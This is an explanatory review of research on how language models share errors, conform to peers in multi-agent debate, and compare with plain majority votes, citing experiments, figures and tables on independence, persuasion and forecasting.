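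Faulty answer keys can make accurate models look more alike than they are. Suppose two judges each get 5% of two-option questions wrong, independently, but the key is wrong on 3% of questions. On those questions, both judges usually give the true answer and are marked wrong. Their measured error correlation is 0.33 instead of 0. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that faulty questions caused at least three-quarters of the apparent errors on eight benchmarks. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that later benchmarks had inherited mistakes from MMLU-Pro, one of the question sets that Goel and colleagues used. Part of the trend among accurate models could come from such mistakes.

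In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) detected shared errors without an answer key. They asked models separately about two claims, exactly one of which is true, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models both accept both claims, they share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the researchers showed that at least 2% to 11% of what two models jointly accepted was false, depending on the dataset. The actual share, calculated from the known answers, was 8% to 37%. The test gives a lower figure because it misses errors when models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, and so don't contradict themselves.

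### Newer models and open-ended questions

Shared errors also appear among more recent models. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found 14 graduate-level science questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong. The two models chose the same wrong option on ten of them, about twice as many as their preferences for particular answer letters would produce. The sample is small and may include faulty questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

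Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.1%, so these correlations understated how often the whole group would fail. In a smaller test, 18 models all failed on the same 5 of 63 difficult programming problems.

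Multiple-choice questions can hide such failures, because one model out of many is likely to guess right. Chen gave models 79 science questions in two formats. Each question got at least one right answer when the models were given options, but all the models were wrong on ten questions when they weren't. A panel of five language models graded the open answers, so shared errors among the graders may have affected this count. Code review is closer to the open format when the reviewer has to explain the flaw.

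### Why separate models make the same mistakes

Most evidence about causes comes from comparing finished models, which differ in many ways at once. Goel and colleagues point out that a causal test would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do.

Shared training data has the clearest mechanism. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that models reproduce factual errors from their training text, so models from two companies that train on the same web pages can make the same mistake. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found that three models' forecasting biases across five topics resembled those of human forecasters from before ChatGPT's release. This is consistent with the models having learned the biases from human writing, but five topics are too few to be sure. Spiro also reports a correlation of 0.77 between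 the models' errors, but this isn't comparable with the other figures here because each error is a forecast minus the same outcome. Two forecasters who always say 50% would therefore have a correlation of 1.

Post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, is another plausible cause. Goel and colleagues found a stronger trend toward similar mistakes among instruction-tuned models. But post-training also removes some common misconceptions that models learn from their training text, so it may make errors less alike in some areas. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues also found that switching from the usual transformer architecture to Mamba may not be enough to make errors more diverse.

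Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, could also pass on mistakes, but the evidence is circumstantial. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models. Goel and colleagues excluded pairs of models from the same developer partly to avoid this effect, but that doesn't rule out distillation between companies.

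The prompt can also cause shared errors. Ding shuffled the answer options and found that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini both tended to avoid option D, whatever it contained. Agents with the same tendency can make the same error if they all see the options in the same order. In Ali (2026), *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, one model's errors on different questions were related only when all the questions in a run used the same random seed or the same worked examples.

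Different models can also misread a question in the same way. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) found correlations above 0.95 between the errors of Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini models when they estimated how strongly variables were related. On real datasets, the correlations fell after the researchers removed the part of the errors that came from confusing a variable's overall association with its effect when other variables are held fixed.

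Kohli found that rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding some randomness left n_eff between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Each change applied to all nine judges at once, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if each judge had a different prompt.

### What a different model adds

Copies of one model are a weak check on each other, even in separate contexts. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found strong correlations between repeated judgements by the same model in every setting it examined. Ding drew 50 answers per science question from GPT-4.1. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of the answers agreed, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

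Mixing models helps somewhat. In Chen's tests, repeated answers from the best model had an error correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. For a group of three, the lower correlation raises the effective number of independent answers (n_eff) from 1.15 to 1.63. The mixed group was 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average. On mathematics problems the gain was 2.0 points, which chance could explain.

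Choosing models from different families does not guarantee that they will share far fewer errors. In Kohli's main test, correlations were only 0.047 higher within families than across them, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families. Gorbett and colleagues found a larger difference using simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another type, the correlation was also lower across families, but the share was slightly higher.

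The reason is that shared errors depend on accuracy as well as correlation. If two models each have an error rate of *p*, the chance that both are wrong is

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

If each model has an error rate of 20%, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering each model's error rate to 17.5% while ρ stays at 0.36 has almost the same effect. A developer who adds a weaker model for diversity can therefore lose more accuracy than the diversity adds. Across the 455 possible trios of 15 models, Chen found that a majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member on a difficult benchmark and 2 points less accurate on an easier mix.

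Chen also notes that no vote can choose a right answer that none of the models gave. When every model is wrong, separate contexts only preserve the wrong answers, and replacing one panel member with another makes no difference. The system needs either new evidence, such as the result of running the code, or a model that can solve the problem.

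## How one model's answer changes another's

Models that never communicate already share many errors, and reading one another's answers can add more shared errors. Experimenters measure this effect by having a model answer a question alone, showing it messages from other agents, and asking it again. Some experiments use messages from real agents in a debate, and others use messages written by the experimenters.

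### Deciding before reasoning

*Who Convinced Whom?* reports the most detailed experiment. It used 2,400 questions, split equally among knowledge and reasoning, moral and political judgement, and safety, which includes whether to refuse a request. A reference answer exists for 1,700 of them. On the rest, such as whether legislators should face term limits, the researchers could measure influence but not accuracy. They tested three open models with 8 to 10 billion parameters: Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Three copies of one model answered each question separately, then debated for three rounds, in which each copy read its own full response and those of the others. In the solo control, each copy received the same message without the others' responses.

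An agent that changes its answer usually writes out its reasoning before stating the new answer. To test whether the reasoning came before the change, the researchers returned to the responses in which agents had switched. They gave the model everything the agent had read but nothing it then wrote, and added the opening words of a final answer. They took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer without new reasoning.

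In Qwen's debates, this forced answer matched the agent's eventual answer in 65.4% of switches, compared with 22.3% in the solo control. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma. In roughly half or more of the switches, the model already favoured its new answer once it had read its peers, and the reasoning it wrote afterwards supported that choice.

The researchers checked this on Qwen by inserting other text before the forced answer. The gap between debate and the solo control remained when they used neutral filler of the same length as the missing reasoning. It almost closed when they used reasoning about a different question, with 52.6% for debate and 48.0% for the solo control, but this result is harder to interpret because the change came mostly from a rise in the solo figure.

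An early decision can still be a careful one. The peers' messages contained full arguments, and an agent that has just read a sound argument doesn't need to work it out again. But the reasons an agent gives for switching are weak evidence of why it switched. If a code reviewer switches its verdict to "safe" and then writes two paragraphs about why the code is harmless, those paragraphs may have played no part in the decision.

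### Arguments, reputations and labels

The researchers also measured which parts of a message moved the reader. They compared the probability that the model gave to the peer's answer with the probability it gave to its own previous answer:

*m* = log(*p*(peer's answer)/*p*(own previous answer))

For Qwen, seeing only the peers' final answers raised *m* by 0.59, which multiplies the odds in favour of the peer's answer by 1.8. Seeing their reasoning without the final line raised it by 1.31, which multiplies the odds by 3.7. Reasoning accounted for 69% of the two effects combined for Qwen and 60% for Gemma. However, the researchers removed only the line that stated the final answer, so the reasoning may still have revealed it. Also, *m* measures only how far a message moved the reader, so a high value does not mean the argument was sound.

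In another test, the prompt described the peer as a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. In a third test, the researchers swapped the labels, so that the peer's text appeared as the reader's own previous answer and vice versa. The table gives the factor by which each change multiplied the odds in favour of the affected text.

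| Change | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary member of the public becomes professor | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Poor track record becomes strong | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| Peer's text becomes the reader's own | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

It is reasonable to give more weight to a good track record than to a title, but the models could not check either. A system that describes its agents to one another should therefore give only track records it has measured.

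After a blind commitment, an agent that sees its recorded verdict again during the discussion may hold on to it simply because it is labelled as the agent's own, much as people hold on to a first preference. A system can keep the verdict on record without showing it to the agent again.

The researchers also blocked the models' attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of its context, from reaching the peers' messages. This removed all of the measured influence in Llama and Gemma but only 80% in Qwen, which also carries information forward in another way. Blocking attention to a message therefore doesn't always have the same effect as leaving the message out of the context.

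### What debate did to the group

For each question, the researchers compared the majority answer from the first separate responses with the majority answer after three rounds of debate and after three solo rounds. They left out questions with unreadable answers. Unreadable answers were most common in the first round, so counting them as wrong would have made debate appear to add about three points of accuracy.

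Debate raised the majority's accuracy by 1.2 percentage points over the first vote for both Qwen and Gemma. Llama's overall gain of 0.5 points could be due to chance. Its majority's accuracy rose from 73.9% to 78.1% on safety questions but fell from 75.7% to 71.6% on knowledge questions.

In all three models, agents were more likely to agree unanimously on a wrong answer after debate than after solo rounds. The rate was 9.8% after debate and 6.6% after solo rounds for Qwen, and 19.2% and 11.8% for Llama. For Gemma, it was 3.6 points higher after debate. When two or more Llama agents first gave the same wrong answer, all three ended up giving it 76% of the time after debate, compared with 43% after solo rounds.

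In groups that began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, the agent in the minority switched to the majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases, depending on the model. For Qwen and Gemma, this share was about the same whether the group's final answer was right or wrong.

The researchers extended the debates to twelve rounds on 600 questions. On questions where the first answers differed, three debating agents were ultimately equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes (n_eff), compared with 1.70 to 2.10 in the solo control. The earlier formula gives an error correlation of 0.90 to 0.97 after debate and 0.21 to 0.38 without it. Selecting only questions with initial disagreement makes the solo agents seem more independent than they generally are. On all questions with reference answers, n_eff after three rounds was 1.07 with debate and 1.27 to 1.62 without.

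Long debates also removed almost all the disagreements that a maintainer could use to decide which answers to check. After twelve rounds, Qwen's agents agreed on 99.3% of the 600 questions with debate and on 83.6% without it.

These figures come from three small models, one set of English questions and one format, in which three identical agents read everything the others write. Claude Opus 5 wrote 610 of the questions, and the researchers document no independent human check of their reference answers. However, *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models also follow their peers. All the frontier models tested did so, strongly when the peers' answer was close to the model's own and hardly at all when it was far away.

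### Who seems to be speaking

Much of what looks like deference to peers also occurs when no peer is mentioned. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) had six open models of up to 9 billion parameters answer questions, then inserted six lines asserting the same wrong answer and asked again. When the lines were attributed to a panel of expert professors, the models abandoned 79.4% of their correct answers. When the lines read "The answer is B", with no speaker, the models abandoned 66.5%. When they were only asked to double-check, they abandoned 10.3%.

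The models seem to treat the asserted answer as evidence. In a smaller test with two of the models, describing the same lines as an unrelated random string reduced the share of answers they abandoned from 97% to 52%. Hiding the agents' names would therefore leave most of the influence in place. Separate contexts also need to exclude unsigned conclusions, such as "this change is safe" in a shared file.

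Group labels still affect how often a model adopts other participants' answers. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested 12 open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters on nine tasks. They used only questions that a model had answered correctly alone, and showed it seven scripted participants who all chose the same wrong letter. With no labels, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. The rate rose to 16.7% when the participants were labelled as members of the model's own group, and fell to 7.6% when they were labelled as members of another. These are averages over three kinds of group: AI systems and humans, model families, and an arbitrary Group Blue and Group Green. The arbitrary groups produced the largest drop, to 4.2%, although the colours were unrelated to anyone's reliability.

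In Asch's experiments, one accomplice who gave the right answer reduced conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. In Soffer and colleagues' experiments with models, one correct participant without a group label did not change conformity on average. All four models with at least 27 billion parameters followed the majority slightly less, but five smaller ones followed it more.

When participants had group labels, a correct participant could make the model more likely to adopt the majority's wrong answer. The model adopted the wrong answer 21.4% of the time when the majority came from its own group and the correct participant from another, and 5.2% of the time when the groups were reversed. Soffer and colleagues give the example of a human reviewer who objects after several AI reviewers have approved a code change. In their tests, the model adopted the wrong answer of a majority labelled as AI assistants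 17.4% of the time when the majority was unanimous, and 20.0% of the time when one participant labelled as human gave the right answer.

Asking the models to reason before answering reduced the unlabelled rate from 13.3% to 6.7%, and most of the differences between groups became too small to distinguish from chance. Reasoning may help most when a model has not yet done any, which would reconcile this result with the debates in which agents decided before they reasoned. Those agents had already worked through the question in the first round and could reread what they had written, while the models that Soffer and colleagues tested saw seven letters and no earlier reasoning of their own.

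### Misleading and correcting

The majority in these tests was always wrong, so a model that ignored everyone would have had a perfect score. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) also tests what happens when the majority is right. Four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions, saw the answers of six simulated peers, and answered again. Qu and colleagues call a change from right to wrong a harmful revision and a change from wrong to right a beneficial one.

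Qu and colleagues used a mixed group of peers as the baseline. When the peers instead all gave the same wrong answer, models changed 62.9% of their initially right answers to wrong ones, up from 15.6%. When the peers were all right, models corrected 51.5% of their initially wrong answers, up from 32.7%. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. They acknowledge that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, and that peers who give no reasons offer little help with them.

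The baseline also exaggerates the difference. In the mixed group, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the right answer already had the most votes. Switching to all-right peers added three votes for that answer, while switching to all-wrong peers removed its three votes and gave all six to a single wrong answer, a much larger change.

Hu and Qu used the same pool of questions and included the same four models, but their baseline was a plain request to double-check, which favoured no answer. When they asserted an answer six times without attributing it to anyone, harmful revisions rose from 10.3% to 66.5% and beneficial ones from 7.6% to 63.1%. The two increases are almost equal, which suggests that the models moved towards whatever answer they read, right or wrong.

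Differences between models fit this explanation. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5% of its right answers when all its peers were wrong and corrected 98.2% of its wrong answers when they were all right. Gemma-2-9B gave up only 18.4% and corrected 5.0%. Qwen almost always followed its peers and Gemma rarely did, but neither was good at distinguishing right peers from wrong ones. Results also vary in live debates. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that Ministral agents abandoned 70% of their correct answers on a set of difficult arithmetic problems after reading their peers' work, while Qwen2.5-7B gained more correct answers than it lost in one setting.

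Peers can also make wrong answers more alike. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, 56.8% of initially wrong answers changed to that answer, compared with 20.7% in the mixed group.

### Resisting wrong peers and accepting right ones

If models follow right and wrong peers about equally, an instruction to stand firm should stop them from following either. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested this with 23 open models of 14 to 70 billion parameters. They measured resistance, the share of right answers a model keeps when a unanimous group is wrong, and receptivity, the share of wrong answers it corrects when a unanimous group is right.

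Without any intervention, resistance averaged 74.9% and receptivity 59.6% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, resistance was 17.8% and receptivity 94.3%. A model that can't check an answer has little basis for choosing its own over another. Across MMLU's 57 subjects, models followed a wrong group more on subjects where they were less accurate (a correlation of −0.92). Differences between models were related to their accuracy but not their size.

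Hussain and Nielbo then tried five prompts meant to reduce conformity, each of which required an immediate answer. Every significant gain in resistance came with a significant loss of receptivity, and the averages lay close to one downward-sloping line. The strongest prompt, which asked the model to reflect, raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3 points. Hussain and Nielbo wrote one prompt to avoid this trade-off by telling the model to decide on the merits and favour neither itself nor the majority. That prompt raised resistance by 4.9 points but lowered receptivity by 10.7 points.

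At those rates, the reflection prompt improves a model's accuracy only if a unanimous group is wrong in at least about two-thirds of the cases where the model disagrees with it and one of them is right. That is rare among equally capable agents. If five agents are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question and answer independently, one that disagrees with the other four is almost 13 times as likely to be wrong as right. Even if the other four have only copied one equally accurate agent, the one that disagrees is as likely to be right as wrong, and the prompt still does more harm than good.

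Unlike the other prompts, having models work through the question before answering raised both rates on the 20 MMLU subjects where a model can derive the answer, such as mathematics and physics. Resistance rose by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. On subjects that depend on recall, neither changed reliably. On SimpleQA and a set of difficult science questions, reasoning involved the same trade-off as the other prompts. Hussain and Nielbo classified subjects as derivable or recalled after seeing the overall pattern, but a rater who knew nothing about the study classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

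Their explanation is that a prompt can change how much weight a model gives to its own answer, but it can't give the model information about which answer is right. A completed derivation adds information that doesn't come from the peers. They predict that looking something up or running code would work even better, but they haven't tested this. For the Wasmtime change, the equivalent would be to have each reviewer open the calling code instead of telling it to trust its own judgement.

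### Controlling exposure instead of firmness

The trade-off applies when an agent answers only once, after seeing its peers' answers. With blind commitment, the system already has an answer the agent gave before seeing the others, so the agent can revise without being told to resist its peers' influence.

Soffer and colleagues recommend committing first, then aggregating, then discussing. Neither their experiments nor Hussain and Nielbo's test this order, so the case for controlling exposure is still an inference. That case would be weaker if committing made agents less willing to accept corrections, and the effect of the "own" label suggests that it might. Qu and colleagues also found that models which had reasoned their way to a wrong first answer were more likely to keep it, even when all their peers were right. A direct test would compare agents that commit first with agents that don't,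 and measure both resistance and receptivity in the revised answers. If commitment raised resistance but lowered receptivity, it would have the same drawback as an instruction to stand firm, at least in the discussion.

The recorded vote also matters less if agents can learn to tell good arguments from bad ones. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this. A model solves a mathematics problem several times, reads two of its own solutions, which often disagree, and receives a reward if its next answer is correct. They report that the training improved accuracy both in debate and when models answered alone.

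They explain the gain by extending the urn model of debate. Their agent adds one ball for every answer it reads, then more balls based on its own critique of what it has read. If the right answer's share of these extra balls is higher than its share of the agent's current belief, the agent's expected accuracy rises. In the earlier example, five agents who started with 3.5 balls for the right answer and 1.5 for the wrong one stayed at 70% on average. If each agent's critique adds another two balls, 1.8 of them for the right answer, the average rises to 8.8 out of 12, or 73%. But mathematics is also where reasoning alone raised both resistance and receptivity. Selective training would be a more serious alternative to controlling exposure if it also worked for questions that a model can't work out for itself.

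The reasoning result complicates the inference in another way, because the models in that test could see their peers' answers while they reasoned. Hussain and Nielbo advise having each agent finish its derivation before it sees its peers' answers, but this result suggests that when agents can derive the answer, they may need less protection from early exposure than that.

A system can also control which peers an agent reads. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, trained a controller that uses the similarity of the agents' answers and reasoning to choose which peers each agent reads in the next round. They report higher accuracy at a lower cost than other debate methods. A second controller adjusts how random each agent's output is, so the choice of peers may not account for all of the gain.

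## Discussion compared with a plain vote

A debate between language models usually starts with separate answers, and a system could simply take a vote on those. If the final answer is better than one agent's answer, the improvement may come from having several answers, from the discussion, or from both. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) made debate popular with *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. They had several copies of one model debate and reported that this improved both reasoning and factual accuracy.

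For the reasoning tasks, they also counted votes without a debate. Debate scored 81.8% against 69.0% for voting on arithmetic, and 85.0% against 81.0% on grade-school mathematics. They did not make this comparison for the factual tasks, so those results can't show whether any improvement came from reading other answers or just from having several.

### Counting the first answers

Choi and colleagues compared voting and debate on seven benchmarks. Five copies of a model answered each question, and the majority of these first answers was the plain vote. The agents then debated for two, three or five rounds, and the researchers counted their final answers. In some debates every agent read all the others' responses, in some each agent read only a few, and in some a central agent combined the responses after each round.

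| Average accuracy over seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds, every agent reads all the others | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Two rounds, each agent reads only a few others | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Two rounds through a central agent | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Longer debates lowered these averages further, except for Qwen with a central agent. The vote also requires fewer responses: five, compared with fifteen when five agents revise twice.

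Much of the vote's lead over discussion for Qwen comes from arithmetic. One agent was right on 81% of the arithmetic problems and the vote on 99%, but the group was right on only 76% after two rounds in which every agent read all the others' answers. Five agents with unrelated errors, each right 81% of the time, would have a correct majority on about 95% of problems. The vote probably did even better because wrong sums rarely match, so the wrong votes split.

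With arithmetic excluded, Qwen scored about 73% with both the vote and the two-round debate. For Llama, the vote still beat the best debate by about two points. Debate scored slightly higher on a few benchmarks. On questions about everyday knowledge, for example, Qwen scored 85.7% with the two-round debate and 83.0% with the vote.

The arithmetic result is the reverse of the one from 2023. In that experiment the vote was right only 69% of the time, so there were many errors for debate to correct. When the vote is already right 99% of the time, debate can correct very few answers and could turn many right ones wrong.

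Choi and colleagues also tested a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. On grade-school mathematics, it scored 94.3% with a vote and 94.0% with the best debate. The two methods tied on a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a text. The researchers gave the smaller Qwen agents different personas, with mixed results. A team that included a "doctor" and a "psychologist" scored 84.2% on medical questions with its best debate and 82.4% with a vote. Another team with personas scored 89.0% on grade-school mathematics with its best debate and 93.7% with a vote.

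Their martingale theorem implies that debate needs some bias toward right answers, so they tried to add one. In one version, agents could not change a right answer once they had given it. This raised average accuracy to 82–84%, well above the vote, but it requires knowing the right answer. Two practical versions used the majority answer as a substitute. In one, agents kept any answer that matched the previous majority, and in the other, they adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. In debates where every agent read all the others, both versions reached about 76% after two rounds, still slightly below the plain vote.

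### Voting after a discussion

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of ending a discussion between agents. Three agents with different expert personas discussed questions from six benchmarks. With voting, they talked for three rounds and then chose among their final answers. With consensus, they stopped as soon as enough of them agreed with the current answer, which took 1.4 rounds on average. Neither method is a plain vote, because the agents read one another's messages before deciding.

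With Llama 3 8B, voting did better than consensus by 13.2 percentage points on reasoning tasks, and consensus did better by 2.8 points on knowledge tasks. Most of the gap on reasoning tasks comes from MuSR, a set of murder mysteries, on which voting scored 54.8% and consensus 28.4%. Kaesberg and colleagues attribute much of this to the small model not following the prompt in the consensus condition. Llama 3 70B did follow the prompt, and with that model consensus scored slightly higher than voting on MuSR.

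With the larger model, voting's average lead on reasoning tasks fell to 4.4 points, nearly all of it from one reading-comprehension test, and consensus's lead on knowledge tasks fell to 0.7 points. A single 70B agent that reasoned step by step scored higher than the average for either method on four of the six benchmarks. The choice between voting and consensus therefore seems to matter less than the headline figures suggest, and discussion may add little for a capable model.

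Kaesberg and colleagues also had agents discuss for between one and ten rounds before voting on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning. Accuracy tended to fall slightly as the discussion grew longer, although it jumped at the tenth round. Adding agents raised accuracy slightly.

Changing how the discussion began had a larger effect. By default, one agent proposed an answer and the others responded in turn. When every agent first drafted its own answer, accuracy on StrategyQA rose by 3.3 points on average. It rose by 7.4 points when the agents drafted separately and then saw only one another's solutions from the previous round, without conversation.

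Sharing only reasoning, with the final solutions hidden, lowered accuracy by 6.4 points and made the agents' answers more alike. Telling agents to be critical added only 1.1 points, and the gain was not reliable. Kaesberg and colleagues did not tally the agents' separate drafts before any exchange, so their results favour having agents start separately but don't show whether the discussion that followed was worthwhile.

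In a further test, agents saw the group's final answer and could challenge it. They did so less often when they could also read the discussion (60% less often on StrategyQA). Reading it may have made them too trusting, or it may have given them good reasons to agree. The challenges did not improve the results, and on reasoning tasks they made about 3% of the answers worse.

### Overturning a wrong majority

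A plain vote can't correct a majority that starts out wrong. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) studied whether discussion can, using logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and spies may do either. Agents have to work out every player's role from what the players say about one another.

The standard team had three models of different strengths: GPT-5 nano, Qwen Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each model first assigned a role to every player. The models then discussed the players one at a time, and after each discussion they could change their answer for that player. Wu and colleagues took the majority answer for each player as the team's solution and had a stronger model break ties.

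With four players, the share of puzzles that teams solved completely rose from 17.3% in the initial vote to 69.3% after discussion. It rose from 6.0% to 46.7% with six players and from 3.3% to 36.0% with eight. However, the initial vote was a poor baseline. On the four-player puzzles, the average agent's first solution was completely right 35.3% of the time, about twice as often as the vote. The roles in a puzzle depend on one another, so voting on each player separately can combine parts of several solutions into one that no agent proposed and that contradicts the players' statements. A vote between complete solutions might have avoided this.

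The average agent also improved, from 35.3% to 77.1% on the same puzzles, so the poor baseline can't explain the whole gain. But the main comparison has no control in which agents work alone. Going through the players one at a time gives each agent several more chances to find a contradiction, even if it reads nobody else's answer. Weaker agents could also improve by copying the strongest one, which is consistent with the finding that a team's performance depended mainly on how strong its models were.

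Wu and colleagues then tracked how agents' judgements about individual players changed. Agents that started in a correct majority ended up right more than 97% of the time. Among agents that started in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up right 34.4% of the time, GPT-5 mini 30.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in the standard team only 3.6%.

Teams rarely overturned a wrong majority, but of all the changes Wu and colleagues tracked, this one had the strongest positive association with a team's final accuracy. The association was stronger in larger puzzles. Part of it is built into the measure, because a team gains a right answer from discussion when it overturns a wrong majority but gains nothing when it keeps a right one.

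Early disagreement also helped. After adjusting for puzzle size, initial accuracy and other factors, Wu and colleagues found that teams that started without a clear majority on some roles later identified 8.5 percentage points more roles correctly. Neither a second pass through all the players nor showing agents one another's confidence made a detectable difference. These results suggest that discussion is most useful when the first answers conflict and the agents can check each step of an argument. The logic puzzles make such checking unusually easy, because a wrong role assignment usually leads to a contradiction.

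### Forecasting alone and then together

Forecasts are harder to check, since no argument can prove one right when it is made. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested discussion on 202 yes-or-no questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. All the outcomes were known by the time of the analysis, but the models' training data ended before the questions were published.

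Each model in a group of three first made its own forecast. It then read the other two models' probabilities and reasons, reviewed its own, and could update its forecast once. Schneider and Schramm compared the median of the first forecasts with the median of the second. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others used three copies of one of these models. In half of the conditions all three members received the same background notes, and in the other half each received different ones.

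They scored the forecasts by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.693.

| Group and background notes | Before reading others | After | Change | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, same notes | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Different models, different notes | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
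| Copies of one model, same notes | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Copies of one model, different notes | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

The improvement from 0.501 to 0.481 is equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the actual outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. The gain is small, but forecasters who already use several models can get it with three more responses. Brier scores, which are less sensitive to extreme forecasts, led to the same conclusions.

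The evidence for the gain is moderate. Schneider and Schramm ran four main tests without adjusting the *p*-values for multiple testing, and none of the values fell below 0.0125, the threshold under a standard correction. The improvement with different notes was about as large but more variable, so chance could easily explain it. Even the separate forecasts were no more accurate with more notes, so the experiment is a weak test of whether models can pool evidence.

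There was also no control in which models forecast twice alone, so some of the gain could come from the second attempt. But groups of copies of one model also forecast twice and did not improve, which makes this less likely. Their scores got worse mainly in the Gemini groups, although each model had too few questions for a reliable comparison. Copies probably have less to learn from each other, since they tend to make the same mistakes and give similar reasons.

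All the models in this experiment committed to a forecast before they read anyone else's. The result therefore supports discussion after a blind forecast, but it can't show what would happen if models discussed a question first. It also doesn't conflict with the Estimize result, because users there saw other forecasts before they made their own.

### Opinions without a right answer

Some questions offer no way to tell whether a group has become more accurate. Fadel and colleagues asked agents about abortion, climate policy, immigration and whether a country's politics should move to the left, and measured how widely the agents' opinions varied. Each run used 25 copies of one model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The copies had different personas, such as a nurse or a shop owner, and their initial opinions were spread evenly on both sides of neutral.

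The agents wrote a few sentences in each of ten rounds. From the second round on, they read their own previous text and that of their neighbours in the network. In one network every agent read all the others, in another each agent read about six others around a ring with a few shortcuts, and in the third most links lay within two clusters. In the solo control, the same agents read only their own text. Another model scored each text from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for), and Fadel and colleagues used the variance of these scores to measure the spread of opinion.

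In 98 of 108 runs, the group ended with less variance than the same agents did alone. The table shows the averages. The groups' round 2 values are calculated from the share of their total loss of variance that had occurred by then.

| Variance of opinions | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent alone | 0.573 | 0.315 | 0.324 |
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.573 | about 0.26 | 0.075 |
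| Ring with shortcuts | 0.573 | about 0.29 | 0.165 |
| Two clusters | 0.573 | about 0.25 | 0.097 |

By round 2, the agents that worked alone had lost almost half of their variance, 80% to 92% as much as the groups had lost, so peers can't be the main cause of the early drop. The prompt may explain part of it, because only the first round told agents to match the strength of their wording to their assigned opinion. Without that instruction, agents with strong opinions may have written more moderately.

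Peers had an effect mostly in later rounds, when variance kept falling in the groups but stayed almost level among agents working alone. By round 2, the gap between groups and solo agents was only about a fifth of its final size. Fadel and colleagues cite the groups' early loss of variance as a reason to collect judgements before agents interact. The final gap supports that advice better, since most of the early loss also occurred among the solo agents.

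In 53 of the 108 runs, every agent that still held an opinion ended up on the same side, and in 21 of these runs, all 25 agents reached the same extreme. Averaging would have brought the groups close to neutral, because their initial opinions were balanced. If a user polled one of these one-sided groups at the end, the result would look like overwhelming support for a position that only about half of the agents had favoured at the start.

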